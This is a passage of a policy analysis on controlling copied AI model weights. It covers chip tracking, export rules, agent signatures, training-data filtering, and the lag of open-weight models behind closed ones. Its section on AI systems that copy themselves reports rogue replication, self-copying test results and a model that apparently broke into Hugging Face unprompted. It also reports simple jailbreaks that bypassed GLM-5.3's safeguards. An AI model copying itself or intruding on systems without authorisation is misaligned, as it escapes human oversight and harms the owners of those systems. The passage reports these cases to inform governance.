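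This scheme doesn't affect unencrypted weights that are already in circulation. An operator needs the key k only to decrypt c into the weights W, so someone who already has W can skip every step above and run the model on any hardware with enough memory. Encrypting the developer's copy afterwards doesn't change anyone else's. This applies to every open-weight model published so far, and to any closed model stolen before the developer encrypts it.

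To stop those copies, legislators would need the opposite rule, under which chips run only approved files. A chip would first have to detect that it was running a language model. Running one mostly involves multiplying large tables of numbers, as does a lot of scientific software, so the rule would either miss disguised models or require approval for ordinary research. It also wouldn't affect the chips people already own. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose "model locking" and other hardware controls in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, a plan for pausing AI development, but they acknowledge that not all controls requiring hardware changes are ready to deploy.

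### Identity checks for people who rent chips

Many researchers want cloud companies to identify their customers, as banks must. Before renting out chips, a company would verify the customer's name and ultimate owner and compare them with government lists. It would then record how much computing power the customer used, and report or disconnect anyone who broke the rules. If the customer wanted to run a large model, the company could also ask for the model's registry number.

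The technology to enforce a registry through chips or online services exists, but deciding whom to check is difficult. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a review of ways to govern AI models in use, points out that identity checks suit large customers who book long training runs. Companies that answer questions for millions of users instead get a constant stream of small requests, many from other programs. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers, but it had not finished the rule when President Biden left office a year later.

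The rule now in force, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is narrower. It took effect on November 19 and deals with Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries because they can't buy them. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres and chip exporters must investigate who owns their customers. Faisal (2026) reports in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* that data centres already above the limit have until February 17, 2027 to get a licence.

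"Significant" here means more than 12 million points of "total processing performance", according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's points are roughly its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives

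989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 points.

The limit therefore equals about 760 H100s. Eight H100s, enough to run Kimi K2, are about 1% of that. One data centre could rent an eight-chip server to each of 94 Chinese companies and stay below the limit, even if all of them were running stolen models. The rule wouldn't apply if somebody in Ohio or France rented the chips.

This threshold is sensible for the rule's main purpose of stopping Chinese companies from training advanced models on American chips. It may also restrict large-scale use of a copied model. As Ansari explains, developers increasingly get better results by letting a model try a problem many times or reason at length, which can take about as much computation as a small training run. Someone with eight chips can do this only slowly. But lowering the limit to eight chips would require data centres to investigate thousands of small customers, nearly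 all of them lawful, and the checks would still miss anyone who owned their chips.

The November rule also removed an export classification for AI model weights. The Biden administration had created it in January 2025 for the most advanced closed models, as part of a wider system that the government never enforced. American export policy has thus moved further toward controlling chips instead of model weights.

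### Tracking chips, and the ones that get away

A cloud company can check its customers only if it has the chips, so officials also want to know where chips go after a sale. The most direct method is to send a chip a message and time the reply. Signals in fibre-optic cable travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a reply takes t milliseconds to come back, the chip can be at most

d = 200 × t / 2 = 100t kilometres away.

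A reply within one millisecond, for example, means the chip is within 100 kilometres of the computer that sent the message. An operator can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make the reply arrive faster than the cable allows. Each chip also needs a secret key, or another machine could answer for it.

Nvidia has a tool that tracks the location of its chips. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the company announced on November 30 that it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says the tool uses signal delays and data from the servers, and covers more than 100,000 chips. That is a small share of the millions of data-centre chips Nvidia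 sells each year.

Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds* (2026) adds that Nvidia gave no starting date, and cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that such methods are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to identify the country, but not to distinguish Singapore from the Malaysian city across the strait. The methods also don't show what the chip is doing.

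Congress may soon make chip tracking compulsory. The *Chip Security Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) originally gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location checks on advanced chips. The version before the House in June 2026 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) allowed a year and called for a mechanism that could reliably show whether a chip had gone illegally to a forbidden destination.

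The chip industry's trade association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Rep. Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said that Nvidia's representatives had privately replied "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible* (2026). Nvidia hasn't confirmed this, but its November announcement makes Foster's account more plausible. The bill as drafted would also accept inspections or companies' own statements in place of timed messages, and a smuggler could arrange a false statement much more easily than a fast reply.

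The bill is one of three that congressional leaders have agreed to attach to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026) describes the three bills in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Blackwell is the generation of Nvidia chips after the H100 and H200.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it would do | Effect on a copied model |
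|---|---|---|---|
| Remote-access rule | In force | Require licences for large-scale rental to Chinese companies abroad | None below about 760 H100s |
| AI Overwatch Act | Bill | Block Blackwell-class sales to China for at least 18 months, and restrict remote access | Makes large Chinese deployments more expensive |
| Chip Security Act | Bill | Require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad | Could expose a smuggled chip, but not the model on it |
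| MATCH Act | Bill | Restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines | Very little for years |

Chip smuggling is already large enough to weaken these controls. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on December 3 that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody can count successful smuggling directly. A copied model needs only one eight-chip server, and 140,000 chips would fill 17,500 of them.

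Most people with a copied model don't need smuggled chips to run it. The June text of the Chip Security Act covers only chips that go to a foreign country or change hands inside one, so it wouldn't affect a server in Texas. It also wouldn't add tracking to older chips that stay where they are. Eight 80-gigabyte A100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2020, have as much memory as eight H100s, though they are slower. Even if a tenth of the remaining chips failed each year, 59% of existing chips would still work after five years. Two Apple desktop computers ran Kimi K2 Thinking, and Apple's desktops are well below the performance threshold for American export controls on AI chips.

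Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest "offline licensing" as a stronger measure. A chip would do a set amount of work and then stop until its owner installed a new licence, which wouldn't require an internet connection. A smuggled chip would eventually become useless because its owner couldn't renew the licence. This would improve on tracking because officials wouldn't have to find the chip. But the licence would limit only how much work the chip does, so anyone with a licensed chip could still run a stolen model on it.

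### Refusing service to unidentified agents

Businesses could insist on knowing who runs an AI agent before letting it book flights, open accounts or pay bills. They couldn't impose this check on a model that only answers questions on a private computer, because it works without their cooperation.

Cryptographic signatures make this fairly simple. An operator creates a pair of keys, registers the public key and keeps the private one. Its agent signs each request with the private key, and the website checks the signature with the public key. The website can then look up the operator in a registry and decide whether to accept the request. If the agent misbehaves, the registry can cancel its key, and every participating website will then refuse the agent's requests.

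Companies began to use such systems in 2025. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests, and Cloudflare, which handles traffic for roughly a fifth of all websites, helps those sites check the signatures. Visa, Mastercard and Google each announced a way for an agent to prove that a customer has authorised a purchase. These companies mostly want to prevent fraud and let useful agents through, so they identify the operator and the customer but usually not the model.

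A registered operator could still run a stolen model and sign its requests with a valid key. Ansari lists lying about which model is running as one way a company that deploys models could cheat. A website could also demand a signed report from the chip, but that would bring back all the difficulties of protected hardware.

Ansari rates 20 methods of monitoring, checking or restricting models in use, and finds that 15 already have commercial technology behind them, meaning only that a major provider uses the underlying technology. But Ansari concludes that none of the 20 would be adequate against a government that deployed a model itself. The ratings also involve some judgement, as a second reviewer scored seven of the methods and agreed exactly on five.

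Unsigned agents can also pretend to be people. In August 2025, Cloudflare accused the search company Perplexity of using an undeclared crawler, disguised as a person using Chrome on a Mac, on websites that had blocked its declared crawler. Cloudflare said the undeclared crawler made three to six million requests a day. Perplexity disputed the accusation. Criminals would try this kind of disguise too.

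Websites could respond by requiring people to prove that they are human. Some researchers have proposed "personhood credentials", which would let someone show that they are a real person without giving their name. This would stop some agents from posing as people, but anyone without the right documents or phone could lose access to ordinary services. It also wouldn't stop a person from lending a credential to an agent.

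Even good detection would make many mistakes. Suppose an online shop receives 10 million visits a day, of which 10,000 come from disguised agents. A program that catches 90% of the agent visits and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest would block 9,000 agent visits and about 50,000 human visits. The shop would lose sales, so it would probably choose a more lenient setting and let more agents through.

The approach is most useful against crimes that depend on legitimate businesses. A group that uses a copied model to run scams needs bank accounts, advertising and payment services, and the companies that provide them can refuse to deal with the group. The approach is much less useful against a break-in, because an intruder doesn't need the victim's consent. It can't affect someone who works offline, using a copy to write malicious software or plan an experiment.

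### Leaving dangerous abilities out of the weights

If a model never learned how to do something dangerous, it matters less who has the file. Most safeguards only train a finished model to refuse certain requests, and fine-tuning can undo that training.

A developer can instead filter the training data. It chooses a subject to exclude, such as how to make viruses more dangerous, uses a program to find documents about it, and trains the model on everything else. It then tests how well the model performs on that subject, which other abilities the filtering weakened, and how much further training would restore the missing knowledge.

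O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They removed text related to biological threats from the training data, then trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The filtering took less than 1% of the total training computation, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The models also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on up to 300 million tokens about biological threats, which was more than ten times better than earlier methods that altered a finished model.

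These are the strongest results so far for resistance to retraining, but the test was small by the standards of a serious adversary. With the usual rule for training computation, it amounts to

6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations.

That would cost less than $100 in computing at 2025 rental prices, even on an H100 running at a tenth of its top speed. Collecting 300 million tokens of specialist text would be harder, so the result is much more reassuring about amateurs than about a state laboratory.

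Other experiments suggest that filtering could work even better in larger models. In *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering* (2026), Neil Rathi and Alec Radford removed medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, so they kept more of the useful material. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, handled medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging because leading models are hundreds of times larger, though nobody has published a comparable test at that scale.

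Filtering depends on finding the dangerous text, and a program will always miss some of it. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that filtering had reduced a model's score on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing would have scored 25%, so the model kept about two-thirds of its advantage over chance.

Shilov and colleagues addressed this problem in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) by training a model so that knowledge of one subject collects in a group of weights, which the developer then deletes. Restoring the knowledge took seven times as many training steps as it did after an earlier removal method. But the model had only about 250 million weights, and the researchers removed general biology, so this is an early result.

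Removing a subject from an existing model is possible but expensive. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee and colleagues trained a model to suppress a subject, then taught a partly scrambled copy of that model to imitate it. The removal was about as durable as if the model had been trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and it took 60–80% as much computation as that training would have. For a frontier model, this could still cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

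Even perfect filtering would have limits. O'Brien and colleagues found that their models could use dangerous information when it appeared in the question or in search results, so a user who already has the right documents could still get help with them. Filtering also suits some subjects better than others. A model can program very well without knowing much about biological viruses, but finding a flaw in software takes nearly the same skill whether the user wants to repair or exploit it.

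Some customers, such as vaccine researchers, will need the knowledge that filtering removes. A developer could publish only the filtered version and keep a complete one on its own servers for these customers. This seems a good arrangement, although the complete version would then be the one worth stealing. New training methods also cannot remove anything from older models that people have already downloaded.

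A registry could help modestly here by recording which subjects a developer had removed and the results of independent attempts to restore them. Officials could then judge, before a leak occurs, how much harm it might do.

### Privacy, competition and surveillance

Hardware controls attract the strongest objections, partly because a mechanism that can disable a stolen chip can also disable any other chip that has it. Nvidia argued in August 2025 that kill switches and hidden access built into chips would give hackers and hostile governments a weakness to exploit. China's internet regulator had summoned the company a few days earlier over suspicions that one of its chips already had such features, which Nvidia denied.

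Supporters of tracking reply that a location check needs no kill switch. The check shows roughly where a chip is, but not what the chip computes. When the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Chip Security Act in March, the chair of the Select Committee on China also argued that the Act would protect American industry by making theft harder. The argument about location checks is convincing, and their poor accuracy even helps with privacy. But the argument doesn't apply to offline licences or encrypted weights, because those work only if somebody can withhold permission.

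Foreign customers could also respond by buying chips from Huawei or another Chinese maker, which the United States can't track. This objection is weaker while Nvidia's chips remain much better and buyers compete for them, but it will become stronger as alternatives improve.

The competition problem is already visible. According to Faisal, citing The Information, before allocating any chips Nvidia now requires neoclouds to list their customers and the capacity each one needs. Nvidia may need this information to comply with the November rule, but it also learns a great deal about the market it supplies. The rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts companies with American headquarters if their suppliers file reports. The government cites the risk of smuggling in those countries. American firms are probably easier to investigate,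 but a local cloud company with an honest record will still find it harder to compete with them.

If developers held the keys to encrypted weights, they could likewise favour their own cloud partners. An independent key holder would reduce that risk but would be an attractive target for hackers. The dispute over agents is also partly commercial. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 for sending a shopping agent to its site disguised as a human customer, and Perplexity accused Amazon of bullying a competitor. A rule that let websites refuse unidentified agents would protect Amazon from thieves, but would also help it exclude rivals.

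Surveillance is the hardest objection to answer. Ansari cites research by Bernabei and colleagues on the privacy problems of controlling computation. He adds that these problems are worse when the authorities monitor how people use models, because individual questions can reveal far more about a person than the existence of a training run does. Technical measures can reduce this problem. In Cheng and colleagues' scheme, for example, the owner could approve a question without being able to read it, but would still know who was asking and how often.

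Many supporters of hardware controls reasonably answer that they don't want to watch ordinary users at all. Al Ramiah and colleagues would control the manufacture, sale and use of chips to stop a few enormous training runs before they produce a dangerous model. They argue that this is better than relying only on rules about how people use models afterwards. Few organisations can assemble thousands of advanced chips, so officials could inspect them all without looking at anybody else's computer.

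Enforcement through chips or online services would not stop people from using copies of a stolen model. To do that, officials would have to monitor single servers and powerful desktop computers, including those that people bought years ago and never connect to the internet.

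## How large is the risk that remains?

Even a registry that works as intended leaves some risk, because some people will run unregistered copies of models. Nobody knows how many people would do this or how much harm they would cause, so any single figure would be a guess. But there is evidence about some parts of the risk.

### The parts of the risk

A copy adds harm only if somebody obtains the weights, can run and adapt them, wants to do damage, and manages it before anyone steps in. The copy also has to suit the purpose better than the other tools that person could have used. If N people might try, the expected harm is roughly

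R = N × w × c × i × u × h,

where each letter from w to u is the share of people who get past one more stage, and h is the average extra harm done by those who get past them all.

| Factor | What reduces it | What a registry changes |
|---|---|---|
| w, obtaining the weights | Better security, and decisions not to publish | A little for closed models, if officials use the entries to press for better security |
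| c, running and adapting them | The cost of chips, and lack of skill | Nothing |
| i, intending harm | Fear of punishment | Very little |
| u, escaping notice until the harm is done | Checks by app stores, cloud companies and police | A good deal for public services, and almost nothing offline |
| h, harm beyond what other tools allow | Repaired software, and controls on dangerous materials | A little, if entries give defenders an early warning |

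Because the factors multiply, a registry that lowered u from 80% to 60% would cut the total by a quarter if nothing else changed. But the factors also affect one another. People who plan serious harm try harder to hide than people who want to sell a chatbot, so a registry probably lowers u most for the operators who would do the least damage.

### An invented example

Suppose 100 people or groups run a model without permission. Sixty sell access openly, 25 use rented cloud computers and 15 work offline. Officials notice 80% of the sellers, 40% of the renters and 5% of the offline operators in time to stop them. All the numbers in this example are invented.

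On average, about 41 of the 100 operators go unnoticed. If a registry checked by app stores and cloud companies raised the first two detection rates to 95% and 70%, about 25 would still go unnoticed, 14 of them offline.

Some sellers might respond by going offline too, which would raise each one's chance of escaping notice from 5% to 95%. If 19 of the 60 went offline, about 42 operators would go unnoticed, slightly more than at the start.

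| Operators who go unnoticed | At first | With better detection | After 19 sellers go offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers | 12.0 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| Renters | 15.0 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Offline operators | 14.3 | 14.3 | 32.3 |
| Total | 41.3 | 24.8 | 41.9 |

The registry can still reduce harm when sellers go offline, because they lose customers. Suppose each unnoticed seller does 10 units of harm, each renter 3 and each offline operator 1. The original total is about 179 units. Better detection reduces it to 67, and it rises only to 75 after the 19 sellers move offline.

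If one of the original offline operators is planning an attack that would do 1,000 units of harm, however, the total harm starts at about 1,128, and better detection reduces it by only 10%, to 1,016. A registry can therefore do much more about common, visible crimes than about a rare catastrophe prepared in private.

### Which operators would a registry affect?

| Operator | Likely source of the model | Technical skill | What it loses if someone notices | Effect of a registry |
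|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals | Open-weight models and stolen accounts | Mixed | Income, and sometimes freedom | Moderate, if they need customers |
| Terrorist groups | Open-weight models | Usually low | The plan, if police hear of it in time | Very little |
| Companies | Licences, downloads, distillation and occasionally theft | High | Contracts, property and reputation | Large |
| States | Their own models, or theft | Very high | Good relations, and sometimes a spy | Almost none |

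Companies are the easiest to influence because they have offices, bank accounts and employees who might talk. States are the hardest because they can steal closely guarded weights, run them on their own hardware, and decide whether their police investigate.

Terrorist groups have usually lacked skill more than information. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists when it sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo in 1993, but it used a harmless vaccine strain and killed nobody. Two years later it killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the city's subway. An AI model that could find the mistakes in such a group's work would be dangerous even if only a few people used it, and those people would have no reason to show it to anyone.

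Criminals are harder to classify. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that many attackers had avoided the best closed models because the provider could later see their methods and targets. A capable open-weight model removes that worry. This is plausible, but some attackers evidently accept the risk. Anthropic (2026) described cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in which attackers used its Claude models. Anthropic can't observe models that run elsewhere, so we can't tell from its cases how many other attackers had already switched.

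### How far behind are open-weight models?

The harm a stolen model adds depends heavily on what people can already download legally. The six-to-twelve-month estimate that Casper and colleagues cited came from older studies, and several newer measurements are lower.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on an index that combines many tests of general ability. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. A publicly available closed model had first reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

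A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model, so an average is more informative than the lag on any single date. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, calculated in May 2026 that the gap had averaged four months since January.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of about 4.4 months from data published by METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI models can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its figure is close to Epoch AI's. If the length of task that closed models can handle doubles every D months, and open-weight models are L months behind, closed models can handle tasks

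2^(L/D)

times as long. Mozilla's figure for D is 5.5 months, which gives a ratio of about 1.74. When the best closed model can complete a 12-hour task about half the time, the best open-weight model can do the same with a task of about seven hours. That is a useful advantage for a thief, but not an enormous one.

The gap varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of following furniture assembly from photographs. For hacking, the most thorough public comparison is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models. It found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The best open-weight model AISI tested was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.AI. It did about as well as a Claude model from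 four months earlier on short tasks, and one from nearly seven months earlier on long simulated attacks.

CAISI, the American government's counterpart to AISI, also found that GLM-5.2 was about as capable at hacking as the same Claude model from February 2026. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a lag of 6-7 months for GLM-5.3, Z.AI's next model. The gap is therefore not shrinking steadily, at least for hacking.

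All these measurements start from the day a closed model became available to the public. As Raschka points out, the companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

### What the lag means for a theft

If open-weight models keep catching up, a stolen model's advantage lasts for about

L + e − s months,

where L is the usual lag, e is how long before its public release the thief took the model, and s is how long the thief needs to get it working. Suppose that L is four months and the thief takes the model two months before release and needs one month to set it up. The advantage then lasts about five months. After that, anyone can download something equally capable, and the stolen copy adds little except perhaps in a skill where open-weight models lag further.

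A thief could do a great deal of damage in five months, and a state that can steal one model may be able to steal the next. A thief might also publish the weights, giving everyone the new abilities at once. The estimate assumes that companies will keep publishing their best models. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will match the unusually large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

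Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model that could build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish without human help. Anthropic gave it only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 security flaws in important software. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that by late September anyone could download a model that was also strong at building complete attacks. The defenders had about five months to prepare, but they would have had almost no time if somebody had stolen Mythos Preview and published it in April.

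NTIA, the agency that advises the US president on telecommunications, used the term "policymaking runway" in a 2024 report for the time between a new ability appearing in closed models and appearing in open-weight ones. This time is the most valuable thing a registry could help protect. If a developer must promptly tell officials about a dangerous new ability in a closed model, the officials can warn hospitals, banks and software companies that an open-weight version may be only months away. They can also check that the few companies holding the closed model's weights protect them well.

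The 2024 registry design is too slow. Its entries are updated only twice a year, so officials could learn about an ability discovered after registration when most of the time to respond had passed. Fine-tuning a registered model would also normally add only a name to the registry, even if it made the model more capable. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.AI achieved GLM-5.3's improvements in coding and independent work entirely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2.

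### What people can do with the models in circulation

Official tests suggest that open-weight models can already attack weak computer systems. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to complete. Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models.

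Another test used 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best closed models did so for about 20 of the flaws. The simulated network was also easier to attack than a real one, because it was built with a route for the attacker and nobody was defending it.

An unreliable model can still be useful to an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt independently had a 10% chance of success, the attacker would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The 10% is a very rough estimate based on one success in ten tries. Attempts are also cheap. AISI estimated that a long attempt on the same simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open-weight model, compared with $85 for the closed models it used. Against a real company, however, each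 failed attempt gives the defenders a chance to notice the attack.

GLM-5.3 is stronger, though it isn't clear by how much. It scored 84.5% on a test of finding known flaws, higher than two leading American models, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It did less well in independent tests by the security company Irregular, where it completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, but behind the leading closed ones.

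Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple methods that failed against Claude. Anthropic competes with Z.AI, which makes GLM-5.3, and benefits if customers distrust open-weight models. But the finding is easy to believe, because AISI also found that safeguards barely hindered it when it tested earlier open-weight models.

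Evidence from real attacks is more limited. Axios reported in August that researchers at the company Dream had found open-source AI agents behind an automated attack on Taiwan's government. An open-source agent can use a closed model, so this alone doesn't prove the attackers used an open-weight model.

The evidence on biology is harder to interpret, because models do better on written tests than their users do in a laboratory. In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44% on difficult questions about practical virology, while expert virologists averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities. But in a trial the research group Active Site published in February 2026, 153 novices tried laboratory tasks similar to those needed to produce a virus. Of those with access to AI models, 5.2% completed the main set, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet.

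The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't turn most beginners into competent virologists. It is weaker evidence about smaller effects, because so few people in either group succeeded. The novices with AI did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. The researchers' best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the range of uncertainty was wide and included no benefit. The best open-weight models of late 2026 are considerably stronger than any model in the trial, and an experienced biologist might gain more from them than a beginner.

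The clearest harm so far is the creation of artificial images of child sexual abuse. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making them. These models are small enough to run on a home computer.

### AI systems that copy themselves

An unregistered copy might also have no human operator. In November 2024, METR published an analysis of "rogue replication", in which AI agents outside human control earn or steal money and use it to run more copies of themselves. METR found no decisive barrier to their numbers growing to thousands or even millions, and expected that the authorities would struggle to shut down copies running in many hidden places.

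Later tests measured some of the necessary skills. AISI reported in April 2025 that the best models could rent cloud computers and copy weights out of poorly protected systems, but struggled to pass identity checks and keep their copies running reliably. In December 2025, it reported that success rates on its self-copying tests had risen from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The tests were simpler than real conditions, but the models tested are now far from the best, so their failures are not very reassuring.

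OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, though there is no sign that they copied their own weights. CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack* (2026) says a model carried out the attack on its own, and quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, calling it "very weird and unprecedented". The case is evidence that a model can break into other companies' computers without being told to, which is one of the abilities a self-copying system would need.

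How fast such a system spread would depend on how quickly people removed it. If the number of copies grows by a share g each month, and defenders then remove a share s, the population keeps growing as long as

(1 + g)(1 − s) > 1.

If the number of copies would otherwise double every month, defenders must remove more than half of them every month to shrink it. Server costs also limit growth. A model of Kimi K2's size on a rented eight-chip server would have to earn about $14,600 a month to cover the rent, unless it broke into somebody else's machines.

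A registry designed for people and companies would have little effect on an AI agent that has no legal identity and no reason to register, though it could help officials contact the model's developer. Identity checks at cloud companies seem more useful for slowing the spread of such agents, since these checks were one of the obstacles models struggled with in 2025.

### Do open weights add much danger?

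A registry is a fairly mild response to the risks of copied models. Some people think the danger doesn't justify even that, while others want governments to stop companies from publishing the most capable models. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, Nvidia's Jensen Huang wants the United States to develop more open models, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei favours more caution. Both companies have a commercial interest in the dispute, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

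Defenders of open models usually emphasise marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds to what already exists. Attackers already have textbooks, search engines, closed models and earlier open-weight models, so one more release may change little. NTIA applied this standard in 2024 and found too little evidence to justify restrictions, though it did not rule out future ones. OpenAI made a similar comparison before it published gpt-oss-120b. It trained the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and found that the result was still weaker than o3 and at most slightly ahead of other open-weight models in biology.

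Asking how much risk a release adds is right for a single release, but the answer can mislead when developers ask it repeatedly. If each of four releases makes an attacker 10% more effective than the one before, every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, even though the four releases together make the attacker 46% more effective. Comparing each model with what people could do before any of the four was released would avoid this problem.

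Open weights also have benefits that closed services can't fully replace. A company can examine evidence of a break-in without sending it to an outside provider, as Hugging Face did, and researchers can study a model's internal workings. Mozilla cites East African farmers who diagnose disease in cassava plants using a model that runs on their phones without a signal. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, told MIT Technology Review that the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent an extreme concentration of power.

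Whether open models help defenders more than attackers depends partly on speed. After a defender uses a model to find a flaw, somebody has to repair the software and millions of users have to install the new version. An attacker needs only one machine without the update. The case for openness would be much stronger if defenders with open models were closing flaws faster than attackers could exploit them. It would also be stronger if new laboratory trials found that the latest open-weight models gave people no significant help with dangerous work.

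Gomes argues instead that restriction would push people towards informal copies, foreign providers and smuggled chips unless governments also offered a supervised alternative. Gomes cites a survey in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or had evidence that employees were using forbidden AI tools. The survey shows that people ignore bans, but it is weak evidence that a ban would drive them to private copies, because the tools were public services whose providers can see how people use them.

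A ban might also reduce the number of users, perhaps by enough to outweigh the loss of visibility. In the invented example, 41 of 100 operators went unnoticed. If a ban discouraged 40 of the 100, and 60% of the rest went unnoticed, there would be 36 unnoticed operators, five fewer than before. If it discouraged only 20, there would be 48, seven more than before. Officials could test Gomes's argument by scanning for open servers and counting downloads before and after a restriction. A fall in downloads from well-known sites with no fall in private use would support the argument.

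Gomes is more convincing about who a ban would harm. According to a 2024 study he cites, only 30 countries had public cloud centres with the chips that AI models usually need. Organisations elsewhere can often run a small downloaded model on ordinary servers, but have no realistic way to train one. A strict American or European ban could leave them dependent on foreign services, or on Chinese companies that continued to publish models.

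People who favour strict limits emphasise that nobody can reverse the release of a model's weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes several levels of access, with developers publishing weights only after showing that they can control the risks. It also argues that the absence of a catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety, because developers might discover a dangerous ability only after releasing a model.

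A delay, unlike a release, is reversible, which can make waiting worthwhile even when a model is probably safe. Suppose that waiting m months for more tests costs users b a month in lost benefits. The model has a chance p of causing harm H if the developer publishes it, the tests have a chance t of revealing the danger, and there is a chance r that somebody else will publish an equally dangerous model anyway. Waiting is worthwhile if

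p × t × H × (1 − r) > b × m.

With invented values of 2% for p, 50% for t and $20 billion for H, the left side is $200 million if nobody else would publish such a model. A three-month delay that costs users $50 million a month, or $150 million in total, is then worthwhile. If r is 50%, the left side falls to $100 million and the delay is no longer worthwhile. (A rival's release would also reduce what users lose by waiting, so this is only a rough guide.)

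Much of the disagreement is about r. Z.AI delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights for safety testing and at first gave only selected security partners access, but anyone could download the model by late September. One country's ban adds little delay if several companies are about to publish models with the same ability, but it could preserve most of the lead time if only one company can do so.

For hacking, the case for strict limits is much stronger than it was when NTIA reported in 2024, because independent testers have now seen an open-weight model complete a long simulated attack. For biology, the direct evidence that models help novices is still weak, but the harm could be vastly larger, so even a small probability might justify a delay. The case would be considerably stronger if a careful trial showed that an open-weight model let people complete dangerous work they otherwise couldn't,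 or if investigators traced a serious attack to such a model. By then, though, the model would already be in circulation.
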